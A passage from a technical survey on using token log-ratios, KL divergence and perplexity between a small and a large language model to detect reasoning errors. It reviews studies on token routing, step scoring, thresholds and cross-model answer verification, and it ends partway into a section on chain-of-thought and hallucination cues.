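The divergence is the average of the log-ratio over every token the small model could have written, weighted by the small model's probabilities. The log-ratio of the token actually written is a single-sample estimate of that average, as the derivation in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) shows. In the shirt example, the small model writes "Add" 60% of the time, with a log-ratio of 3.00, and "Divide" 40% of the time, with a log-ratio of −0.89. The divergence is therefore 0.6 × 3.00 − 0.4 × 0.89, or about 1.44.

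The divergence is never negative. Because $\log z \leq z - 1$ for any positive $z$,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_L) = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_L(v)}{p_S(v)} \leq \sum_v p_S(v)\left(\frac{p_L(v)}{p_S(v)} - 1\right) = 0$$

The last step holds because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The same reasoning applies to whole solutions. The sum of a solution's log-ratios is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the entire text. The average of this sum over many of the small model's solutions is the divergence between the models' distributions over complete texts.

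A single log-ratio can still be negative, as it is for "Divide". Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that an average over a few samples can also be negative, and that such averages vary widely. They recommend computing the exact divergence at each position instead of using only the token drawn there, and prove that this never increases the variance of the estimate.

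The exact divergence is a better measure of how far apart two models are, but it is less suitable for finding errors because it ignores which token the small model wrote. If the small model writes "Divide", the solution has started correctly, but the divergence at that position is still 1.44. The exact calculation also needs both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) cites the bandwidth and storage these require as a reason for scoring only the tokens that the small model wrote.

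As *Muted Distillation* explains, weighting by the small model's probabilities means that this form of the divergence penalises the small model for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the large model, but not for leaving out options that are plausible under it. For example, if the small model omits a necessary conversion from minutes to hours, the missing conversion has no token, so the omission can raise the log-ratio only of the tokens written in its place.

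### Ice cubes in a frying pan

The ice-cube problem that Thinking Machines used as an illustration involves an omission of this kind. It comes from SimpleBench, a set of questions that depend on common sense. In the version on SimpleBench's *Try Yourself* page, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, "some more" at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She put in an average of five per minute while the pan was frying an egg. The question is how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

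Treating the question as arithmetic gives a total of 20 cubes, an average of five per minute over four minutes. Nine went in during the first two minutes, which leaves 11 for the third. Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* lists both 20 and 11 among the six answer options, but the correct option is 0.

The small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, got this problem wrong. The large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, solves it correctly on its own. Thinking Machines shaded each token of the small model's solution by its log-ratio, with darker red for higher values. The tokens that began the misleading phrases were dark, but the wrong final answer was not.

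The large model could solve the problem, yet it gave a wrong answer high probability because a scoring pass measures how likely each token is given the text before it. A solution that has calculated a total of 20 cubes is likely to end with a number based on that total. The log-ratio therefore marks where the solution departs from what the large model would have written, but it doesn't mark every false statement that follows. The earliest high score is the place to start looking for the mistake, and a low score on the final answer is not evidence that the answer is right.

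This is one example, chosen to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often high scores coincide with wrong turns. Training results provide broader but less direct evidence. Thinking Machines used such scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy on AIME24 from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The scores must carry useful information for this to work, but the training drew on about 77,000 prompts with four solutions each, so it could succeed even if many individual scores were misleading. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the scores reflect the large model's preference at each position and don't depend on whether the solution is correct.

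### A few decision tokens

If the log-ratio marks turns in the reasoning, most tokens should score low and a few should score high. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied how concentrated the disagreement between a small and a large model is, and what happens when the large model takes over where they disagree most. The small model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has had no training in long-form reasoning, and the large model was Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode. They tested the pair on six mathematics benchmarks.

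Their main measure is cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary:

$$-\sum_v p_S(v) \log p_L(v) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_L) + H(p_S)$$

where $H(p_S)$ is the small model's entropy. Like the exact divergence, it doesn't depend on which token the small model goes on to write. Unlike the divergence, it can be high when the two models agree. If both models spread their probability evenly over "So", "Then", "Now" and "Next", the divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is 1.39.

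Shen and colleagues found that disagreement was concentrated in a small share of tokens. The Gini coefficient of the disagreement scores averaged 0.936, on a scale where 0 means every token has the same score and a value close to 1 means a single token has all the disagreement. About 8% of the tokens accounted for the salient disagreement. The highest-scoring 1% of tokens occurred mostly near the start of a solution, with a peak about 5% of the way through.

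A high Gini coefficient is partly expected, since most tokens in a mathematical solution are easy for any model to predict. Whether the few high-scoring tokens are harmful matters more. Shen and colleagues didn't label each disagreement as harmful or harmless, but they offer three kinds of indirect evidence.

They first sorted the tokens using a list of keywords, classing words such as "first", "therefore", "assume" and "wait" as planning, and numbers, operators and variables as execution. Planning words made up 1.9% of all the tokens that fitted either class, but 14.1% of those in the 1% of tokens where the two models disagreed most. They made up 33.3% of the tokens that the large model wrote when it took over, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of a 17-fold increase. The second comparison is less fair because it compares the large model's words with the small model's, and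 reasoning models often write "wait" and "let me check". The list also includes "so", "then" and "next", which are often interchangeable, so a planning word isn't necessarily a decision about how to solve the problem.

Shen and colleagues also used the scores to predict which final answers were wrong. Averaging the 100 highest cross-entropy scores in each solution gave an AUROC of 0.773 on MATH500 and 0.851 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The same calculation with the small model's entropy gave 0.718 and 0.817. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the small model's uncertainty, though the large model's probabilities added some information.

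In the third test, the large model replaced a single token whenever the cross-entropy exceeded both a fixed threshold and a multiple of its average over the preceding 64 tokens. The small model then continued. The table gives final-answer accuracy, averaged over the six benchmarks and eight attempts per problem.

| How the system chose tokens for the large model | Share of tokens replaced | Accuracy |
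|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 0% | 13.0% |
| High cross-entropy | 4% | 29.1% |
| High cross-entropy | 13% | 52.4% |
| High KL divergence | 8% | 55.4% |
| High KL divergence | 17% | 65.4% |
| High small-model entropy | 8% | 65.8% |
| High small-model entropy | 20% | 71.3% |
| At random | 25% | 26.4% |
| From the start of the solution | 25% | 25.7% |
| Large model alone | 100% | 78.1% |

Replacing the 4% of tokens where cross-entropy was high helped more than replacing 25% at random or the entire opening of the solution. This comparison is good evidence that the choice of position matters, and TrigReason's overconfidence trigger lacks a control of this kind. The replacements also did little harm. At a replacement rate of 13%, 152 of 400 problems went from no correct attempts out of eight to at least one, while only 3 went the other way. These counts are per problem, so they don't show how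 many of the individual replacements were needed.

The results give less support to the idea that a large model is needed to find the positions. Triggering replacements on the small model's own entropy gave 65.8% accuracy with 8% of tokens replaced, compared with 55.4% for KL divergence at about the same rate. Shen and colleagues present the entropy trigger as an alternative that needs less computation, since it uses the large model only when a token is due to be replaced, but on these figures it was also more accurate. They report that positions of high cross-entropy and high entropy overlap heavily. Some overlap is expected because entropy is one of the two terms in cross-entropy. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern using a measure without the entropy term. In its experiments with Qwen3 models on mathematics, tokens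 with low probability under the small model were especially likely to show a large gap between the two models.

It is also unclear how many of the replaced tokens were mistakes. In one published example, the small model has to add up the goals in a football match. On its own, it misreads who scored what, gives totals of 42 and 13.5, and falls into an endless loop. When the large model takes over at certain tokens, the small model reaches the correct total of 16. The large model's contributions include "Hmm", "But here", "Wait" and "Let me check again". These phrases make a model without reasoning training stop and check its work, but they don't themselves correct a wrong number. That change in behavior may account for much of the gain, and a small model that already reasons at length would gain less from it.

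The approach also worked with other models and subjects, although it needed more replacements or produced smaller gains. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4.6% alone and 55.4% with about 20% of its tokens replaced, compared with 64.8% for the model that supplied the replacements. On 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, replacing 5% of tokens raised accuracy from 22.5% to 37.1%, compared with 63.2% for the large model, but replacing only 1% lowered accuracy to 18.8%.

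### Separating harmless differences from harmful ones

In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) labelled the differences directly. They reversed the usual roles: the large model, DeepSeek's R1-32B, wrote the solutions and the small one, R1-1.5B, scored them. They counted a disagreement when the small model's most probable next token differed from the one the large model had written. This test is cruder than a log-ratio. If one model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two words and the other splits it 49 to 51, their top choices differ even though the log-ratio is only 0.04.

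The two models' top choices differed at 10.8% of positions across 7.6 million tokens of mathematics, code and question answering. To find out which differences mattered, Fu and colleagues had the large model continue from both versions to the end of the sentence. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the two sentences and labelled the difference neutral if they were equivalent, or divergent if the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed. For example, "Let us think about it step by step" was a neutral substitute for "Let's think step by step". A divergent difference occurred in a problem involving 9999², where the large model wrote that the square was hard to compute and should be rewritten, while the small model would have started writing out a number.

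| Type of question | Top choices differed | Divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the differences were therefore harmless. In mathematics, only about two in five were divergent, so a detector that flagged every difference in top choice would raise more false alarms than useful warnings, even if every divergence were an error. Some divergences aren't errors, because a divergent token takes the sentence in a different direction, and a problem can often be solved correctly in several ways. For example, computing 9999² directly is valid if the model gets the number right.

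Fu and colleagues checked the labels on 17 AIME24 problems that the large model could solve. When the system used the small model's token everywhere except at divergent positions, it solved 16 of them. They write that the small model produced only 3% of the tokens, but they must mean the large model, since the system used the small model's token wherever possible.

Labelling each difference this way is too slow for everyday use, so the researchers trained a small neural network, called a router, to predict divergence. The router uses only information from the small model, including its 100 highest logits and its internal state. This information can be enough because the small model's entropy was, on average, 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere. When the router predicts a divergence, the large model generates that token.

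On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, this raised accuracy from 12% for the small model to 55%, close to the large model's 57%. The large model wrote 12.4% of the tokens. Fu and colleagues then trained a second router to catch every difference in top choice, including the neutral ones. With this router, the large model wrote 14.4% of the tokens, but accuracy reached only 40%. The gap is nine problems, and each system attempted each problem once. It still suggests that separating neutral from divergent differences helps, because a system with a limited number of replacements wastes some of them on changes of wording.

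The two studies differ on where the important tokens are. Shen and colleagues found them mostly near the beginning of a solution. Similarly, *Less is More* (2026), a study of which tokens are useful in on-policy distillation, describes the last 100 tokens of a solution as algebra that any solver could finish once the strategy is fixed. In R2R, by contrast, the router called the large model throughout the reasoning, most often at the beginning and end of each line of thought.

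The difference may come from whose text the models were reading. Shen and colleagues measured where the models disagreed strongly in solutions that the small model wrote without help. Once such a solution contains an error, the rest follows from it and looks predictable to the large model, as the final answer did in the ice-cube example. In R2R, the large model kept correcting the text, so the small model could diverge again at each later decision. A similar effect may explain why Shen and colleagues' large model wrote about 13% of tokens, even though they set the threshold so that 5% of the tokens in unassisted solutions would exceed it. Harder problems could also account for part of the increase. If this explanation is right, scoring a finished solution once will show the first error more clearly than any later one, and a user who corrects the first should have the small model continue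 from there and score the new text.

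## How are token scores turned into a score for a step?

A system that flags or rewrites whole steps needs one number per step, but a step of 40 tokens has 40 log-ratios. The perplexity ratio combines them by taking the mean. Alternatives include the worst token's log-ratio, the share of tokens past a threshold, and the highest average over a short moving window.

### How the mean dilutes a mistake

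In the earlier example, "x = 12." where the right value was 15, the four log-ratios add up to 3.00. Their mean is 0.75, which gives a perplexity ratio of about 2.1. Now suppose the small model makes the same mistake in a longer sentence, with 36 more tokens on which the two models agree exactly. These tokens add nothing to the sum, but the mean now divides it by 40:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\left(\frac{3.00}{40}\right) \approx 1.08$$

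The wrong token still has a ratio of 19.2. If one token has a ratio of $R$ and the models agree on all the others, the perplexity ratio of an $n$-token step is $R^{1/n}$. With a cut-off of 1.15, the mean would catch this mistake only in steps of up to 21 tokens.

The mean has an advantage too. Small differences in wording push some log-ratios up and others down, and these partly cancel in an average.

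One remedy is to average only over tokens in mathematical expressions, as Lee and colleagues do in STEER. If the 36 extra tokens were ordinary words, this would bring the perplexity ratio back to 2.1. But it would also exclude "Add", the word that made the shirt calculation go wrong.

Multiplying the small model's token probabilities gives a step score without dividing by the number of tokens, $n$, but it penalises long steps. *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable* (2026) compared this product with mean entropy for choosing training examples and found that mean entropy gave better results overall.

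### Using the worst token

The largest log-ratio in a step stays the same however many agreeing tokens surround it, but a single unusual word can raise it. Four invented steps of 40 tokens each show how the rules differ. Each ratio compares the large model's perplexity with the small model's, and the window is eight tokens long.

| Step | Perplexity ratio (mean) | Largest token ratio | Tokens with a ratio above 2 | Highest window ratio |
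|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 1.08 | 19.2 | 2.5% | 1.45 |
| One unusual but harmless word | 1.08 | 20.0 | 2.5% | 1.45 |
| Wrong phrase of eight tokens, each at 2.5 | 1.20 | 2.5 | 20% | 2.50 |
| Sound step, every token at 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 0% | 1.10 |

No rule separates the wrong digit from the harmless word, because the two steps have almost the same token scores. The sound step in the last row has a worse mean score than the step with the wrong digit. The largest token ratio is eight times as high in the step with the harmless word as in the step with the wrong phrase. Longer steps are also more likely to contain an unusual word. If each sound token independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the cut-off, using the largest ratio will flag 2% of sound four-token steps and 18% of sound 40-token steps.

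Unusual but harmless words can distort one-model scores. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examined the tokens that most often had low probability under the model that wrote them. Some expressed doubt, such as "messed" and "misunderstood", but others were interchangeable words such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just". Comparison with a large model removes this effect unless the large model assigns the word a much lower probability than the small model did. For example, if the large model almost never opens a sentence with "Okay", the log-ratio can be high even though the word is harmless.

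A compromise is to average the few worst tokens. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that selects the five least probable tokens in a step, so that a single outlier has less influence. The paper uses these tokens to choose which of the model's internal states to combine, but the same rule could be applied to log-ratios. In the 40-token step with the wrong digit, the five highest log-ratios average 0.60, a ratio of 1.8, and adding more tokens on which the models agree would not lower this average.

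### A minimum rule in practice

Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, use the worst token in a system called SpecGuard. A small model drafts 16 versions of each step, and a separate program picks the version most similar to the others. SpecGuard then finds the lowest log-probability that the small model gave to any token in that version:

$$L_{\min} = \min_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

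This is a one-model score, equivalent to taking the step's highest token perplexity. SpecGuard combines it with a score based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. For each token, the system estimates how much of the attention goes to the question and to previously accepted steps, and again keeps the lowest value. It rescales both minimums to run from 0 to 1 and accepts the step if

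$$0.3\,\tilde{L} + 0.7\,\tilde{G} \geq 0.7$$

where $\tilde{L}$ is the rescaled log-probability and $\tilde{G}$ the rescaled attention score. Otherwise the large model writes the step.

With these weights, the attention score matters more than the log-probability score. A step with an attention score of 0.9 passes if its log-probability score is at least 0.23, but a step with the highest possible log-probability score fails if its attention score is below 0.57.

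The sampling settings also limit what the minimum can detect. The small model samples only from its most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 80%, so it always picks a token that has more than 80% on its own. A low minimum therefore comes from a position where no token was that probable, never from an unlucky draw where the model was nearly certain.

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers with Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Gaokao 2023 contains problems from China's college entrance examination, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems.

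| System | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 83.0 | 94.7 | 66.8 | 40.6 |
| Large model with majority voting | 84.9 | 95.2 | 68.8 | 41.0 |
| Minimum log-probability only | 83.2 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 39.7 |
| Both scores, log-probability weight 0.3 | 85.4 | 95.8 | 69.4 | 41.2 |
| Both scores, log-probability weight 0.5 | 85.0 | 95.7 | 68.5 | 40.4 |
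| Both scores, log-probability weight 0.7 | 84.4 | 95.6 | 65.5 | 40.2 |

When the system used only the minimum log-probability to check steps, it did about as well as the large model alone. Adding the attention score raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, and accuracy fell again as more weight shifted back to log-probability. Purohit and colleagues describe accuracy as stable across the weights, but on Gaokao 2023 it fell by about 15 of the 385 problems. They explain that log-probability alone accepts high-confidence steps that are poorly connected to the question.

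They also varied the acceptance threshold, the layers they took attention from, and the removal of very small attention values. On MATH500, thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave accuracies of 83.6%, 85.4%, 84.2% and 85.1%, with no clear trend. They did not try replacing the minimum with a mean, so their results don't show which is better.

### Shares and moving windows

The share of tokens past a threshold is less sensitive to outliers because a token with a ratio of 200 counts no more than one with a ratio of 3. But like the mean, it dilutes an isolated error in a long step. One bad token is 25% of a four-token step but 2.5% of a 40-token step. TrigReason also uses a share of this type, but it counts tokens with low perplexity.

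A moving-window score is the worst average over any run of a fixed number of neighbouring tokens. It suits mistakes that extend over a phrase, as the third row of the invented example shows. Window length matters a great deal. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses windows of 2,048 tokens to score whole solutions. In a window that long, a single token with a ratio of 19.2 would raise the average ratio only from 1 to 1.001. The method's confidence score is not a perplexity ratio, but averaging dilutes it in the same way.

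Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested different window lengths on 8,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, one of TrigReason's small models. The score was the model's own confidence, and AUROC measured how well it separated right from wrong whole answers to the same problem. On MATH500, the 2,048-token window had an AUROC of 0.585, and a running average that mostly covers the last few hundred tokens reached 0.684. On GSM8K, no other window beat the 2,048-token window's 0.625. Preferring shorter solutions did at least as well on both benchmarks.

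Other studies also disagree about the best window length. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the windows in each answer and found fairly stable AUROCs across window lengths, with 128 tokens best or nearly best for two small models. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that as the groups of tokens grew longer, a similar score became worse at separating right from wrong solutions, then better again. Both studies scored whole answers, so their results offer little guidance on window length for a single step.

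### Does average step perplexity identify wrong steps?

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, tested average perplexity as a score for single steps. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered medical and biology questions. The researchers computed each model's perplexity on its own steps and labelled each step as factually correct or not.

| Model | Questions | AUROC | Errors caught |
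|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 0.61 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biology | 0.48 | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 0.53 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.61 | 27% |

Perplexity was only slightly better than guessing, and for Qwen on biology questions it was no better. With Qwen, a threshold that caught 62% of the errors on medical questions missed nearly all the errors on biology questions. Entropy and the highest token probability gave similar results, so the problem is not specific to perplexity. These were factual questions, where a model may state a false belief fluently, so arithmetic slips could behave differently.

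*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) reports a more favourable result for mathematics. It ranked steps from 8,000 solutions generated by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, first by the mean log-probability of their tokens and again by the grades of a process reward model. The two rankings agreed with an nDCG of 0.90, where the maximum is 1 and the top places get the most weight.

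That figure is less impressive than it looks, because even a poor ranking can have a high nDCG when most items have good grades. If a process reward model grades three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the worst possible order still scores 0.74. The process reward model can also be wrong, so a ranking that agrees with it may still fail to identify errors.

### Importance is not correctness

Two other studies resemble tests of error detection but don't test it. Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, conclude that average step perplexity is an unreliable measure of a step's worth. They took 70 correct solutions and inserted four kinds of useless step: empty summaries, distracted remarks, steps from other problems, and copies of existing steps in the wrong place. They then removed one to eleven steps from each solution and counted how many of the inserted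 steps were among those removed.

Removing the steps with the lowest perplexity worked fairly well for empty summaries, which are predictable. Removing the steps with the highest perplexity worked better for misplaced copies, because text in the wrong place is surprising. A developer would therefore have to know what kind of useless step to expect before choosing between the two methods. Methods based on attention between steps did better overall.

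Cui and colleagues had more success, but they used perplexity differently. They removed each step in turn, measured the perplexity of what remained, and judged the step unimportant if perplexity barely rose. In one experiment, they shortened worked examples of linear equations from seven steps to four and gave them to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as a guide. Its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, compared with 94.8% when they removed steps at random. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell more, from 82.0% to 72.6%, so a step that one model doesn't need may still help another.

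An example from their paper shows how a step's importance differs from its correctness. One-tenth of a class of 40 students is absent, and three-quarters of those present are in the classroom. The step "There are 40 students in the class" is correct but unimportant, because the question already gives the number. If the model instead miscalculated the number of absent students as 5 and then wrote 40 − 5 = 35, removing the wrong step would leave the 5 unexplained and probably raise the perplexity of the remaining text. The test would therefore mark the wrong step as important and keep it.

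An empty summary can also be true but useless. Cui and colleagues' success is not evidence that perplexity finds errors, and Dong and Fan's reported failure is not strong evidence that it can't.

Cui and colleagues also leave the first token of a generated answer out of the average, because it can have a very low probability and distort the result, especially in short texts. Leaving out the first token of every step would remove many harmless openers such as "Okay", but also first words that commit the solution to a wrong method.

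### Comparing models with different tokenizers

If one tokenizer treats "12" as a single token and another splits it into "1" and "2", a developer must add the log-probabilities of the two digits before computing a log-ratio. For a whole step, a common unit is bits per character:

$$\mathrm{BPC}(s) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t \in s} \log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $C$ is the number of characters in the step. Subtracting the small model's value from the large model's gives a counterpart to the mean log-ratio. For "x = 12.", which has seven characters, the difference is 0.62 bits per character. A longer step dilutes this difference too.

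The choice of unit can change a comparison considerably. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) trained language models with two tokenizers and found that their perplexity on test text differed by about 12%, while their bits per character differed by only 0.9%.

Even this unit is not completely neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, examined bits per byte, which is almost the same measure for plain English text. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens for the same text but, in an untrained model that gives every token equal probability, more bits for each token. The two effects don't cancel. On English web text, two such models with different published tokenizers of 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte. That is more than the effect of the wrong value in "x = 12.". The gap between trained models may be smaller,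 but part of it can still come from their tokenizers.

### Setting a threshold for each pair of models

Models with the same tokenizer still need their own thresholds. In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four Llama models score the same algebra solutions, all written by the 70-billion-parameter model. The scores are average perplexities over whole solutions.

| Scoring model | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
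|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3B | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Llama 8B | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Llama 70B | 1.56 | 1.42 |

Zhou and colleagues present the narrow range, from 1.42 to 1.96, as a sign that perplexities are comparable across these models. The narrow range also means that small differences between models matter for error detection. On correct solutions, the 1B model's perplexity is 1.08 times the 70B model's, which is as large as the effect of the wrong digit in the 40-token step. A threshold low enough to catch that digit with one pair of models could flag a large share of correct steps with another pair.

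Three of the four models also assigned lower perplexity to the wrong solutions than to the correct ones. The 70B model answers most of these problems correctly, so the averages for wrong solutions probably come from far fewer examples.

A developer can set a threshold without labels by scoring many steps from the chosen pair and flagging, say, the highest 5%. This sets how many steps are flagged, but the developer needs labelled steps to learn how many of those are real errors.

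## How well do the scores tell right from wrong?

A second model's perplexity separates right from wrong multiple-choice answers fairly well, but it works much less well on written solutions to mathematics problems. For judging individual steps, the perplexity of the model that wrote them is only slightly better than guessing, and detectors trained on labelled errors do far better.

### Cross-model perplexity on whole answers

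Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families, ranging from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to a Llama model with 8 billion. In each of their 15 pairs, the first model answered questions and the second read the answers in a scoring pass. Some pairs combined a small model with a larger one, and others two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families. The second model was always at least as accurate as the first.

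The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; TriviaQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions; and GSM8K, the only one of the three that required step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran TriviaQA both with and without a supporting passage.

These results are for cross-model perplexity, which differs from the perplexity ratio, and for whole answers rather than steps. Each GSM8K solution received a single score, averaged over all its tokens, and counted as right if its final number was right, even if a step was wrong. The table gives the mean AUROC over all pairs.

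| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| First model's perplexity | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.533 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| Second model's entropy | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

Cross-model perplexity was the best of these scores on MMLU, where it beat the first model's entropy in 12 of the 15 pairs. On GSM8K its lead was small, and the first model's own perplexity was close to guessing. Four of the GSM8K pairs used the Gemma model, which solved only 5% of the problems, and cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of about 0.5 in all four. Without those pairs, the average AUROC is 0.66 for cross-model perplexity and 0.63 for the first model's entropy.

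Two pairs closely resemble the case of a small model checked by a larger one from the same family. On GSM8K, when Qwen 7B checked Qwen 0.5B, cross-model perplexity scored 0.664, compared with 0.640 for the small model's own entropy. When Llama 8B checked Llama 1B, the scores were 0.653 and 0.559. The gain from using a second model therefore varied considerably, from 0.024 for the Qwen pair to 0.094 for the Llama pair.

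On GSM8K, having the second model solve the problem itself works far better. Gorbett and Jana flagged an answer whenever the two models' final answers differed, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.898. This probably works well largely because two models that make different mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong number. The drawback is that the second model has to generate a solution to every problem. On MMLU, where an answer is a single letter, comparing answers scored 0.756 and cross-model perplexity scored 0.749 on the same 13 model pairs.

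A method called semantic entropy draws ten answers from the first model and measures how much they differ in meaning, so it needs no second solver. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.728, so sampling the first model repeatedly separated right answers from wrong ones better than one scoring pass by the second model did.

An alternative that needs less compute is to ask the second model whether the answer is correct and use its probability of "Yes" as the score. Gorbett and Jana conclude that this is much less informative than cross-model perplexity, but their GSM8K results are inconsistent. The method scored 0.603 over all 15 pairs, close to cross-model perplexity's 0.623, but only 0.463 in a separate test of eight pairs. Those eight pairs average 0.625 in the 15-pair results, so the choice of pairs doesn't explain the difference.

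In the eight-pair test, the mean AUROC was 0.663 when the whole solution was scored and 0.618 when only the final number was. Gorbett and Jana infer that the final answer carries most of the signal, but the results differed widely between pairs. The AUROC for the number alone was 0.755 when Qwen 7B checked Llama 1B, but 0.456, slightly worse than guessing, when it checked Qwen 0.5B. Wrong numbers may have been predictable from the reasoning before them, as in the ice-cube problem.

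### When only one model is wrong

Gorbett and Jana compared average scores across four cases: both models right, both wrong, only the first wrong, and only the second wrong. Cross-model perplexity rose sharply when only the first model was wrong. When Llama 8B checked OLMo 7B on MMLU, it was nine times the average of the other three cases, while OLMo's entropy barely changed. In the GSM8K example, cross-model perplexity was three times as high and entropy 1.4 times as high.

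Average perplexity exaggerates the separation because a few extremely improbable tokens can dominate the average. In one TriviaQA example, average cross-model perplexity was about 46,000 when only the first model was wrong and 97 when both were right. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. The four cases still show a limitation, as cross-model perplexity doesn't spike in the same way when both models are wrong.

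A second model can help even if it is no larger than the first. On MMLU, AUROC correlated only weakly (0.12) with the gap in accuracy between the two models. The best pair, OLMo 7B and Qwen 7B, reached an AUROC of 0.896. Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in training can matter more than greater ability, because models from different families make different confident mistakes.

The evidence that diversity itself helps is weaker. OLMo was the first model in both of the best same-size pairs on MMLU, and the other four same-size pairs had an average AUROC of only 0.69. The two same-family pairs averaged 0.83, so a larger model from the same family can also work well as the second model. On TriviaQA, a more accurate second model helped, with a correlation of 0.63 between the accuracy gap and AUROC. On GSM8K, there was no clear trend.

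Cross-model perplexity had its lowest AUROC, 0.42, when Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers on TriviaQA with a passage. The two models' accuracies were only one percentage point apart, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they share the same weaknesses. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Mistral's own perplexity did even worse, at 0.30, so its right answers usually had higher perplexity than its wrong ones. Mistral's entropy worked well, at 0.85. When Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B's answers to the same questions, cross-model perplexity scored only 0.47, despite an accuracy gap of 13 points.

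Some feature of the correct answers, such as unusual names or wording, may have raised both models' perplexity. Dividing one perplexity by the other would cancel part of this effect, so these pairs would be a good test of whether a ratio is better than cross-model perplexity. Gorbett and Jana don't report that comparison.

### Deciding which questions to pass on

Gorbett and Jana also used the scores for routing, which means sending the most suspect questions to the second model and keeping the first model's answers to the rest. If the first model's accuracy is $a_1$, the second's is $a_2$, and routing a fraction $c$ of the questions gives accuracy $a(c)$, the share of the accuracy gap recovered is

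$$\mathrm{PGR}(c) = \frac{a(c) - a_1}{a_2 - a_1}$$

Their routing score is the average of this share over all values of $c$ from 0 to 1. They state that random routing scores 0, but their formula gives 0.5. Routing a random 30% of the questions recovers about 30% of the gap, and the same holds for other values of $c$, so the shares average about 0.5.

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a routing score of 0.803, compared with 0.546 for the first model's entropy. On GSM8K, the average scores were 0.628 and 0.583. Two GSM8K pairs with accuracy gaps of about seven points raise these averages, because dividing by a small gap inflates the score. One of these pairs scored 1.155, which is possible because sending only some questions to the second model can give better results than sending all of them. Without the two pairs, the averages are 0.57 and 0.53, both close to what random routing would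 score.

A low routing score can also reflect a large accuracy gap. Qwen 7B was 66 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 0.5B on GSM8K, so most questions needed the larger model. If Qwen 7B could solve every question that Qwen 0.5B solved, even perfect routing would score only about 0.67. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.537 for this pair, about a fifth of the way from random to perfect routing.

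### How reasoning affects answer probabilities

The weak results on GSM8K may mean that reasoning itself makes errors harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, had the same models answer questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. They first used the probability of the chosen option on multiple-choice tests to predict whether the answer was right.

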